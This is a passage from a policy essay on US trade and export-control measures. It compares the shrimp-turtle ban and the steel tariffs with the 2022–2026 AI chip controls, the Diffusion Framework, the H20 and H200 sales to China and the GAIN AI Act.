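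The State Department at first applied the ban only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Environmental groups sued to extend it worldwide, and the Georgia Fishermen's Association joined as a plaintiff. The fishermen shared the conservationists' interest in a wider ban because they now carried the devices and their foreign competitors did not. The plaintiffs won in 1995, and the ban reached Asia the following year.

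DeSombre (1995) finds that this order of events is typical. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* examines 13 American laws that threaten import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She concludes that the laws were not simply industry's attempts to gain protection. Environmentalists and firms often began by fighting over a rule at home. Once the firms had lost and had to bear the cost of complying, they joined the environmentalists in demanding that foreigners meet the same standard or lose the American market.

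Her book *Domestic sources of international environmental policy* (2000) examines when such coalitions succeed in getting rules adopted abroad. The two most important conditions are that the other country needs the American market and believes Washington's threat to close it. The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains why such coalitions form. DeSombre adds that industry's support makes the threat more believable, because firms that would gain from an import ban will press the government to carry it out.

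India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the shrimp ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade rules generally forbid import bans but allow measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as those measures are not a means of arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. In its 1998 report, *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted most of the American case, agreeing that turtles were an exhaustible resource, that the ban was related to saving them, and that the United States had also restricted its own fleet.

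The Appellate Body objected to how US officials applied the ban. They required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and ignored other ways exporters protected turtles. They even refused shrimp caught by boats using the devices if the boats came from an uncertified country. The United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries about four months. It had also negotiated a turtle treaty in the Americas without making a similar effort in Asia. The judges called the aim legitimate but found "arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination" (quoted in a WTO booklet).

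The United States kept the law but changed the guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a different but equally effective programme, and officials would accept shipments from boats with the devices even if their country had no certificate. American diplomats also opened talks on turtles in the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained that Washington should have reached an agreement before keeping the ban. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that a serious, good-faith effort to reach one was enough. DeSombre and Barkin (2002), in *Turtles and Trade*, note that the 1998 defeat drew wide attention and the 2001 victory almost none. They conclude that the WTO will accept environmental trade restrictions that are fair, show signs of working and come with attempts at cooperation.

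A port inspector can see whether a shrimp net has an escape hatch for turtles. AI safeguards are harder to check, because experts do not agree on which ones would make a frontier model safe, and a government could remove many of them after an inspection. The United States also has a different kind of leverage with AI, because it is refusing to sell chips rather than refusing to buy shrimp, and may lose customers to foreign chipmakers.

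### The steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces and critical industries needed healthy domestic producers, and it wanted mills to run at 80% of capacity. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal. He did not think imports kept his department from getting the metal it needed, and he worried about the tariffs' effect on allies.

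The tariffs covered Japan from the start, and Canada, Mexico and the European Union from June 2018. South Korea, Brazil and Argentina accepted quotas on steel instead. Canada was America's largest foreign supplier of steel and aluminium, and US law counts its industry as part of the American defence industrial base. Trump had said that Canada and Mexico could escape the tariffs by signing a new North American trade agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their steel was a danger. The Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called it inconceivable that anyone could consider Canada a security threat. Canada and the EU retaliated with tariffs.

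In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had relied on a security exception for measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations", and the panels found that the global glut of steel was not such an emergency. The Biden administration rejected the rulings, saying that the WTO had no authority to judge American security, and refused to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked appointments for years. By then the administration had replaced the tariffs on several allies with quotas. Trump ended those arrangements in 2025 and raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

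An earlier set of steel tariffs was much shorter-lived. The United States imposed them in 2002 as temporary relief for an industry struggling with imports, without claiming a threat to national security. Barrett recounts that after the WTO ruled against them, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. The different outcome in 2018 may be partly because the president was different and the WTO's appeals body was disabled. But the national security claim also gave Washington a reason to deny that any outside judge could rule on the tariffs.

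Advanced chips have much clearer military uses than ordinary steel, so the security case for controlling them does not depend on such a stretched definition. But the United States used Section 232 again for its tariff on some AI chips, and foreign officials who remember the 2018 steel tariffs have reason to doubt security claims made under it.

### Which features mattered

The cases differ in whether outsiders could verify the harm, whether domestic firms carried the same burden, and whether foreigners could comply with the rule by changing their conduct.

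| Measure | Harm outsiders could check | Duty on domestic firms | Way for foreigners to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone loss | Yes | Join, or meet the limits outside | Near-total phase-out |
| Shrimp ban before 1999 | Drowned turtles | Yes | Copy the American programme | WTO ruled against its application |
| Shrimp ban after 1999 | Drowned turtles | Yes | Give equal protection by other means | WTO upheld it |
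| 2018 metal tariffs | None shown | No | None, though some negotiated quotas | WTO ruled against them, but they stayed |

The two versions of the shrimp ban are the most useful comparison because they rested on the same statute, protected the same turtles and placed the same obligations on American boats. Binding domestic firms was therefore not enough to make the ban acceptable. The ban became acceptable after the United States gave exporters a fairer way to comply and tried to negotiate, but these changes happened together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

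How long a measure lasts is a poor guide to whether it served its stated purpose. The metal tariffs outlasted a legal defeat, and steelmakers had reason to defend them regardless of military need. Three well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, but in the two that succeeded, domestic firms already faced limits, or expected them soon, when they asked for limits on foreign firms. American chip controls, by contrast, restricted China's access to computing power without first requiring American developers to make their own models safe, so there was no American standard for China to meet in exchange for chips.

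## The chip controls of 2022 and the AI Diffusion Framework

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped most sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials defended the controls mainly as a way to hold back the Chinese armed forces. They emphasized danger from AI models themselves only later. By January 2025 that danger helped justify the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the chip controls to the whole world and controlled some AI models for the first time. The Trump administration abandoned the Framework four months later but kept the controls on China.

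### What the 2022 rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a total processing performance (TPP) score of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, met both conditions, with a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 4,992. Officials would presume denial for most licence applications.

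The speed of the links between chips mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. When the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting.

BIS also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not replace the imported chips with its own. American citizens and companies needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they did not know what the chips were for. BIS said that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it too hard to establish how the chips would be used.

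The entries in the 2022 rules covered chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and related software and know-how. BIS first controlled model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, in January 2025, though some accounts wrongly date that control to the 2022 rules.

### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

The 2022 controls restricted only chips that met both the processing and link-speed tests, so Nvidia could keep selling fast processors to China if it slowed their links. It did this with the A800 and H800, which had link speeds of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was still legal to sell there, although its processing score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

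In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that the link-speed test would end. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of one restricted chip.

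The strictest category included any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres had a density of 6, which put it in that category. If the chip had the same score but an area of 800 square millimetres, its density was only 3, and the exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a licence. BIS also extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and exempted chips for consumer products.

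In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected complaints that the 2022 rules had taken effect too quickly, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components and equipment. But the link-speed test in those rules had let the buyers stockpile H800s for a year. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits.

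### The official reasons

BIS justified the 2022 rules by citing the Chinese state's "military modernization", development of weapons of mass destruction and "human rights abuses". Supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and BIS had already listed four Chinese organisations over supercomputers it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. It also mentioned AI for military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance. Its case did not include the risk of terrorists using chatbots or of an AI system escaping control.

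In the 2023 revision, BIS gave AI models slightly more weight, now arguing that models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and improve their use. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, still described the targets as technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). BIS added that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership, citing the 2018 export control law.

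Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had set out a broader aim three weeks before the first rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He was speaking as much about industry as about defence. He praised the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research, and called technological leadership both a domestic and a national security issue.

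Sullivan did not say that the United States would use its lead to slow down and make AI safer, the argument that would link his policy to catastrophic risk. His aim also has no stopping point, because officials can always argue for a larger lead. They could check whether they had met a fixed target, such as keeping a rival two generations behind.

### How concern about advanced AI entered

Sullivan gave the speech at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to work with allies to deny China the most advanced manufacturing equipment. It also wanted humans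 to keep control of nuclear launch decisions, but it focused mainly on competition with China.

A second route ran through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. He sat on Schmidt's commission and joined the White House in 2021.

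Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan moved from CSET to the National Security Council. In 2020 Khan had co-written a paper arguing for export controls to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. At a Brookings (2022) event a week before the October rules, Chhabra explained the administration's technology policy using the four pillars of Sullivan's speech: investment, talent, protection of American advantages, and alliances.

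The grants, jobs and publications are documented, but it is an inference that these officials wanted the chip controls because they feared an AI catastrophe, or that the grant-maker's priorities shaped the rules. The inference is plausible for Matheny, given his earlier work, but he had left to run the RAND Corporation by the summer of 2022. The policy also had origins outside this network. The first Trump administration had restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and had pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. CSET may have mattered most by supplying people who knew which parts of the chip supply chain the United States and its allies controlled.

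Official interest in the models themselves is easier to establish from 2024. That October, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) said that the memorandum made leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security.

### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) drew on warnings from American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. A model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, might give instructions and troubleshooting advice to people without expertise. This is a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense, and it could come from terrorists as well as governments. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration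 Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) added cyberattacks and mass surveillance to the list of risks but did not mention loss of human control.

BIS combined this with the competitiveness argument from the start. Sullivan said in the same release that the United States had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in America and closely allied countries.

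The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **The United States and 18 partners**, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose own companies could buy chips almost freely.
- **A middle tier** of most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, which faced caps.
- **Countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau**, where BIS would still presume denial. China was the most important of these.

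*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), collected in AGORA, gave each middle-tier country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the US government certain assurances. Small orders did not count towards the cap, nor did data centres run by companies that BIS had pre-approved.

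The control on models covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold President Biden had set in 2023 for reporting to the government. It applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence, though companies from the United States and its 18 partners had a broad exception. The control also covered models trained abroad on American chips.

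The provisions served the two rationales to different degrees:

| Provision | Protection against catastrophe | Advantage for American industry |
|---|---|---|
| National chip caps | Fewer places to train a dangerous model unseen | Limits foreign AI developers, but costs chip sellers sales |
| Exemption for small orders (about 1,700 top chips a year per buyer) | Little lost, since training a frontier model takes far more | Keeps ordinary trade open |
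| Licences for closed weights | Keeps powerful models from hostile users | Keeps them from foreign competitors |
| Exemption for open-weight models | None | Spares developers who publish their models |
| Security standards for data centres | Strong protection against theft | Protects trade secrets, at a cost |
| At least half of an approved American company's chips kept in the United States | Weak, since partners' security could be as good | Strong |
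| No dependence on advanced Chinese chips or networking gear | Some protection against spying | Strong |

The security standards appear to be the provisions most influenced by concern about catastrophe. Approved data centres had to store controlled model weights on dedicated machines and limit how quickly data could leave those machines, to make models harder to steal. They also needed guards or intrusion alarms, vetted staff and outside audits. Applicants for approval in a single country had to explain how they would verify that the chips stayed there, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

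The requirement to keep half the chips at home is much harder to explain by safety alone. American companies with approval to build around the world already had to keep 75% of their chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. Those limits would have kept most chips under friendly governments without favouring American soil. In PBS's *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*, Chhabra, discussing a separate order on data centres that week, says that building them at home would both keep adversaries away from powerful systems and stop the United States from depending on other countries for AI.

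The Framework also left gaps that someone concerned only with misuse would probably have wanted to fill. Approved companies could let customers in the middle tier use a controlled model over the internet, and a would-be bioweapon maker needs only to query a model, not to own its weights. BIS could have left this to other rules, but the Framework itself did not require anyone to test whether a model was dangerous.

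The exemption for open models also covered any closed model that was no more capable than the best model with public weights, even if its training had passed the threshold. There is little point in guarding a capability that anyone can download, but the rule meant that a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing the weights of a better model.

### Who backed it, and why it fell

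Anthropic supported the Framework. In April 2025 it asked for more enforcement funding and, to prevent smuggling, a lower limit on the orders that middle-tier buyers could place without a licence. The Framework suited Anthropic's commercial interests, though the company's data-centre suppliers would have had to meet the security standards.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia stood to lose sales in most of the world, not only in China. Oracle, which builds data centres abroad, also attacked the rule. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but asked the new administration to remove the caps, arguing that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. A group of Republican senators made a similar argument. The rule's defenders replied that China had few good chips to spare, so the United States could set conditions with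 little risk of losing buyers while the shortage lasted.

Foreign governments objected to their rank. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which split the single market in two. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally, faced the same cap as countries with no American security commitment. The rule listed the favoured countries but included no published standard that others could meet to join them. An official concerned only with where a model might be stolen could have ranked countries by their security instead.

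On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the Framework, BIS announced that it was rescinding it. BIS said the Framework would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. President Trump began a visit to the Gulf the same day, during which American companies announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS promised a replacement and would not enforce the old rule in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

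The competitiveness rationale did not protect the Framework. Neither measure needed a vote in Congress, so both could be adopted without industry's support, but that support would have helped the Framework survive a change of president. Nvidia lost one market under the 2022 rules, which had broad support in both parties. The Framework had more safety content, and chip sellers, cloud companies and friendly governments all opposed it. Its text was not the only cause of its failure, since any new administration might have dropped a rule that its predecessor issued a week before leaving office.

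### What happened to Chinese AI

The controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. Epoch AI, a research group, compiled public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that by March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The list covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose their systems, so China's true share may be larger. The United States was also well ahead before 2022.

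In January 2026 Epoch combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale and found that Chinese models had taken an average of about seven months to match American ones since 2023. Stanford's AI Index used people's votes between anonymous chatbot answers and found that the American advantage had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. People vote for pleasant answers as well as capable ones, so the benchmark lag is probably the better guide to the gap in ability.

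Efficiency explains part of the difference. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with the final run costing about $5.6 million. The 2022 rules had allowed exports of the H800, which undercuts the common claim that V3 proves the controls failed. A few months before the V3 report, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

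Smuggling also explains some of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The best evidence that the controls worked is in manufacturing. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans to project that Huawei's total computing power output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. China could make less by itself than even Huawei's earlier output suggests, because the Taiwanese company TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million of the processors for an intermediary. McGuire favours strict controls and Kessler was defending his agency's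 work, but both estimates fit the shortage that Liang described.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and given Chinese rivals the spirit and government support to develop faster. Huang was arguing for his own sales, but the mechanism he describes is credible. Before 2022 Chinese technology companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from domestic firms and help those firms improve. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47.5 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that the Netherlands refuses to sell them, though it had not yet made working chips.

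But China had wanted its own chip industry for years. It set up the first of those funds in 2014, and in 2015 announced a target of making 70% of key components and materials at home by 2025. The controls may have sped this programme up, but they also deny Chinese factories the machines they need most. Because of the controls, China may well become self-sufficient sooner but have much less computing power until then.

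Data from later in 2026 will not easily settle the matter, because in January BIS began to consider sales of the far more powerful H200. The seven-month lag is probably the most important of these figures for catastrophic risk. If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, an American developer would have had about seven months to discover this and prepare defences before a Chinese model could do the same. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone could then download such a model.

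## Selling the H20 and H200 to China

Until 2025, officials of both parties argued that withholding chips from China would preserve the United States' lead in AI. In July of that year, the Trump administration began to argue that selling China chips would do so, although the danger that someone might train a harmful model on them had not changed.

### From a ban to a charge

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,400, half the limit. But it has fast memory, which matters more than raw processing when a developer is running a finished model rather than training a new one. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Sriram Krishnan, a White House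 adviser on AI, spoke of "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to such chips inside China, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

The ban lasted about three months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it went without them. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August it asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue from the sales. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. Any such regulation would have conflicted with both the ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

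In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score, and raised the charge to 25%. Nvidia's chips normally go from Asian factories to Asian buyers without passing through America, but the licensing rule of January 2026 required independent testing in the United States before a chip could go on to China. This detour let the government collect a new 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The tariff exempted chips for American data centres. Its legal basis was Section 232, so the government was citing the security threat from imports to tax chips that were only passing through the country.

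The US Treasury's charge of a quarter of the price is hard to defend on safety grounds. If an H200 in China makes a catastrophe more likely, the payment doesn't change that. At best, the higher price might put off a few buyers.

### What China bought

The Chinese government wanted to limit its companies' purchases. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered Chinese officials because it reminded them of the opium trade, and that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. It adds that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later.

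The H200 did slightly better. Washington granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had not generated much interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In August, China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent on a case-by-case basis. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

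Nvidia's own figures show how little it sold:

| Nvidia's quarter | Chips | Sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | H20, mostly before the ban | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| August–October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| May–July 2026 | H200 | Under $1 billion | Under 1% |
| August–October 2026 | Licensed chips of the H200's generation | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

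The last row combines the sales figure in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) with the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped the shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they might resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

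Sales that were small for Nvidia could still matter for safety. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, nearly forty times the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. The two chips have about the same processing score.

Chinese companies also had other ways to get computing power. A Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), identified more than US$3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. Other companies rented chips in data centres abroad. The day before Kress's announcement, BIS filed a rule requiring exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between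 $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the following year, far more than Nvidia had earned from licensed sales.

### A world that runs on American chips

Krishnan summarized the administration's case as "Winning the AI race = market share." Engineers who learn to program Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, because moving their software to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. Sales therefore lead to more sales, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. If America refuses to sell, Huawei gets the customers and the money. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models. Unless American technology was just as easy to buy, he wrote, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

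The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended the argument from chips to the "full AI technology stack", which includes models, applications and technical standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, compared AI with 5G networks, where Huawei had won foreign customers because America offered no attractive package.

AI Frontiers replies that the comparison fails because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run any developer's model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips. Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order promoting these exports, has acknowledged that America could subsidise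 data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models.

This is a strong reply to the claim about the full stack, but a weaker one to the claim about chips alone, because Huawei might still lose an order for every H200 that a Chinese company buys. AI Frontiers answers that Huawei already makes far fewer chips than China demands. It estimates that Huawei produced about 805,000 in 2025, four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had given Congress. Huawei did not plan to have a rival to the H200 before the end of 2027.

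Beijing's conduct weakens the argument more than Huawei's shortage does. The addiction strategy depends on buyers choosing for themselves, but the Chinese government decided which companies could import chips and how many. It could let in enough H200s to help its best developers and still reserve most of the home market for Chinese chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

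AI Frontiers recommends renting out chips in American or allied data centres. The owners would earn steady income and could vet customers, watch for unusually large training runs and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Renting serves both rationales better than selling, but it will not satisfy governments that want the chips on their own soil.

By September 2026 the two parties were arguing mostly about which was better at competing with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" while pressing for votes on bills to restrict China's access to chips. A White House spokesman replied that Trump had imposed "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that President Biden had allowed sales too. In Roll Call's account, neither side mentioned engineered pandemics or loss of control.

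### Whether a defined harm would have held

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame such reversals on the way the United States wrote its controls. Their argument has three steps:

1. **No defined harm.** Officials warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they never specified what an AI system would have to do to count as a weapon.
2. **Compute as a stand-in.** Regulators can count chips and training operations much more easily than they can assess intentions or effects, so they wrote the rules in those units. Over time, limiting compute became the goal itself.
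3. **A threshold open to bargaining.** Since nobody had tied the number to a particular harm, nobody who wanted to raise it had to show that the change was safe. The discussion could turn to sales and diplomacy.

They cite the H200 approval as an example, saying that "no stable evidentiary burden constrained its reversal". The H20 also fits their view that compute is a poor proxy, since it passed a test based on processing although its value lay in its memory. The January 2026 limits fit this view too, since officials seem to have set them to match existing chips.

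But the definition was missing from the start, and for three years officials mostly tightened the controls, so its absence cannot explain why they loosened them in July and December 2025. Huang's lobbying and the president's wish for a trade deal with Beijing better explain the timing. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said.

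Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by what a system can do or what its user intends. Government evaluators would test new chips, datasets and algorithms on dangerous tasks, such as designing a toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. Chipmakers would have to give the evaluators access to a new chip before getting an export licence, and the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds based on the results.

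If this system had existed in December 2025, the evaluators might well have found that the H200 speeds up dangerous work compared with the H20. Trump could still have approved the sale, because the law leaves licensing to the executive. If the definition had been in a BIS regulation, the bureau could have rewritten it as easily as it rewrote the performance limits. Only an act of Congress forbidding licences for chips that failed the tests, with no presidential waiver, would have bound Trump.

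A definition would still have made the reversal more awkward, because officials would have had to dispute a published test result or admit that they were accepting the risk for the sake of trade. Because there was none, in 2025 they could drop the concern Krishnan had described without addressing it.

The tests might also have favoured the sale. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukrainian forces run small military models on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. If the most likely weapons need so little computing power, withholding H200s does little to prevent them. The proposed definition also leaves room to bargain over what it covers, since it includes anything that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict". It does not mention loss of human control.

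The November 2026 rule shows how a government can tighten controls on a rival while dropping one that protected more directly against catastrophe. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and protect national security. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

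### Disagreement among people worried about catastrophe

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe opposed the H200 sales. They argued that a chip shortage was the main constraint on Chinese developers, and that the sales would bring dangerous capabilities within reach of more companies. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with the developers who would get the chips, but people with no such interest made similar arguments about risk.

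A minority doubt that restricting sales lowers the risk at all. They think that if superintelligence may be close, the priority is for Washington and Beijing to agree to stop or pause, and that hostile measures make this harder. In their view, China will not accept a permanently inferior position, so any deal would have to set the same limit for both countries. The further ahead America is, the more it would have to give up, and the less likely it is to sign. They also doubt that a superintelligence built in a democracy would be safe, and without that assumption there is much less reason to want an American lead.

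In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, selling chips lowers the risk only if it reduces the follower's hostility by a larger proportion than it narrows the lead. The minority's case is therefore stronger for a sale made as part of a negotiation than for an ordinary commercial one. Goodwill can also disappear within a week, leaving the follower with chips that may remain useful for years.

The H20 and H200 are a poor test of whether chip sales can build trust. Lutnick presented the H20 sales as a way to make China dependent, and Beijing responded by telling its companies not to buy. The sales might have gone differently if Washington had offered the chips in return for limits on both countries' most powerful models.

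## The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have let American customers claim an advanced AI chip before its maker could sell it to China. The name stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025, soon after the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. The act is the most openly protectionist of the American chip measures, yet Nvidia portrayed it as the work of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

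### What sellers would have had to certify

The bill worked through export licences. Banks and Warren submitted their text on 2 September, and it appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A company applying to sell an advanced chip to China would have had to certify that:

- it had announced the planned sale, including the price and quantity, and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms;
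- it had given preference to any Americans who asked;
- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, and could not foresee that the sale would cause a backlog or reduce production for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The first two conditions amount to a right of first refusal, which is a right to buy something before the owner sells it to someone else. BIS would have had to reject any application without the certificate, and it could still have refused a licence to a company that met every condition.

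The text covered many chips well below the top of the market. A chip qualified, for example, if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or if its memory could move 1,400 gigabytes per second. The text also included a nonbinding statement that the United States should refuse to export the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This was the only part that gave a chip's power as a reason to withhold it even if American demand was met.

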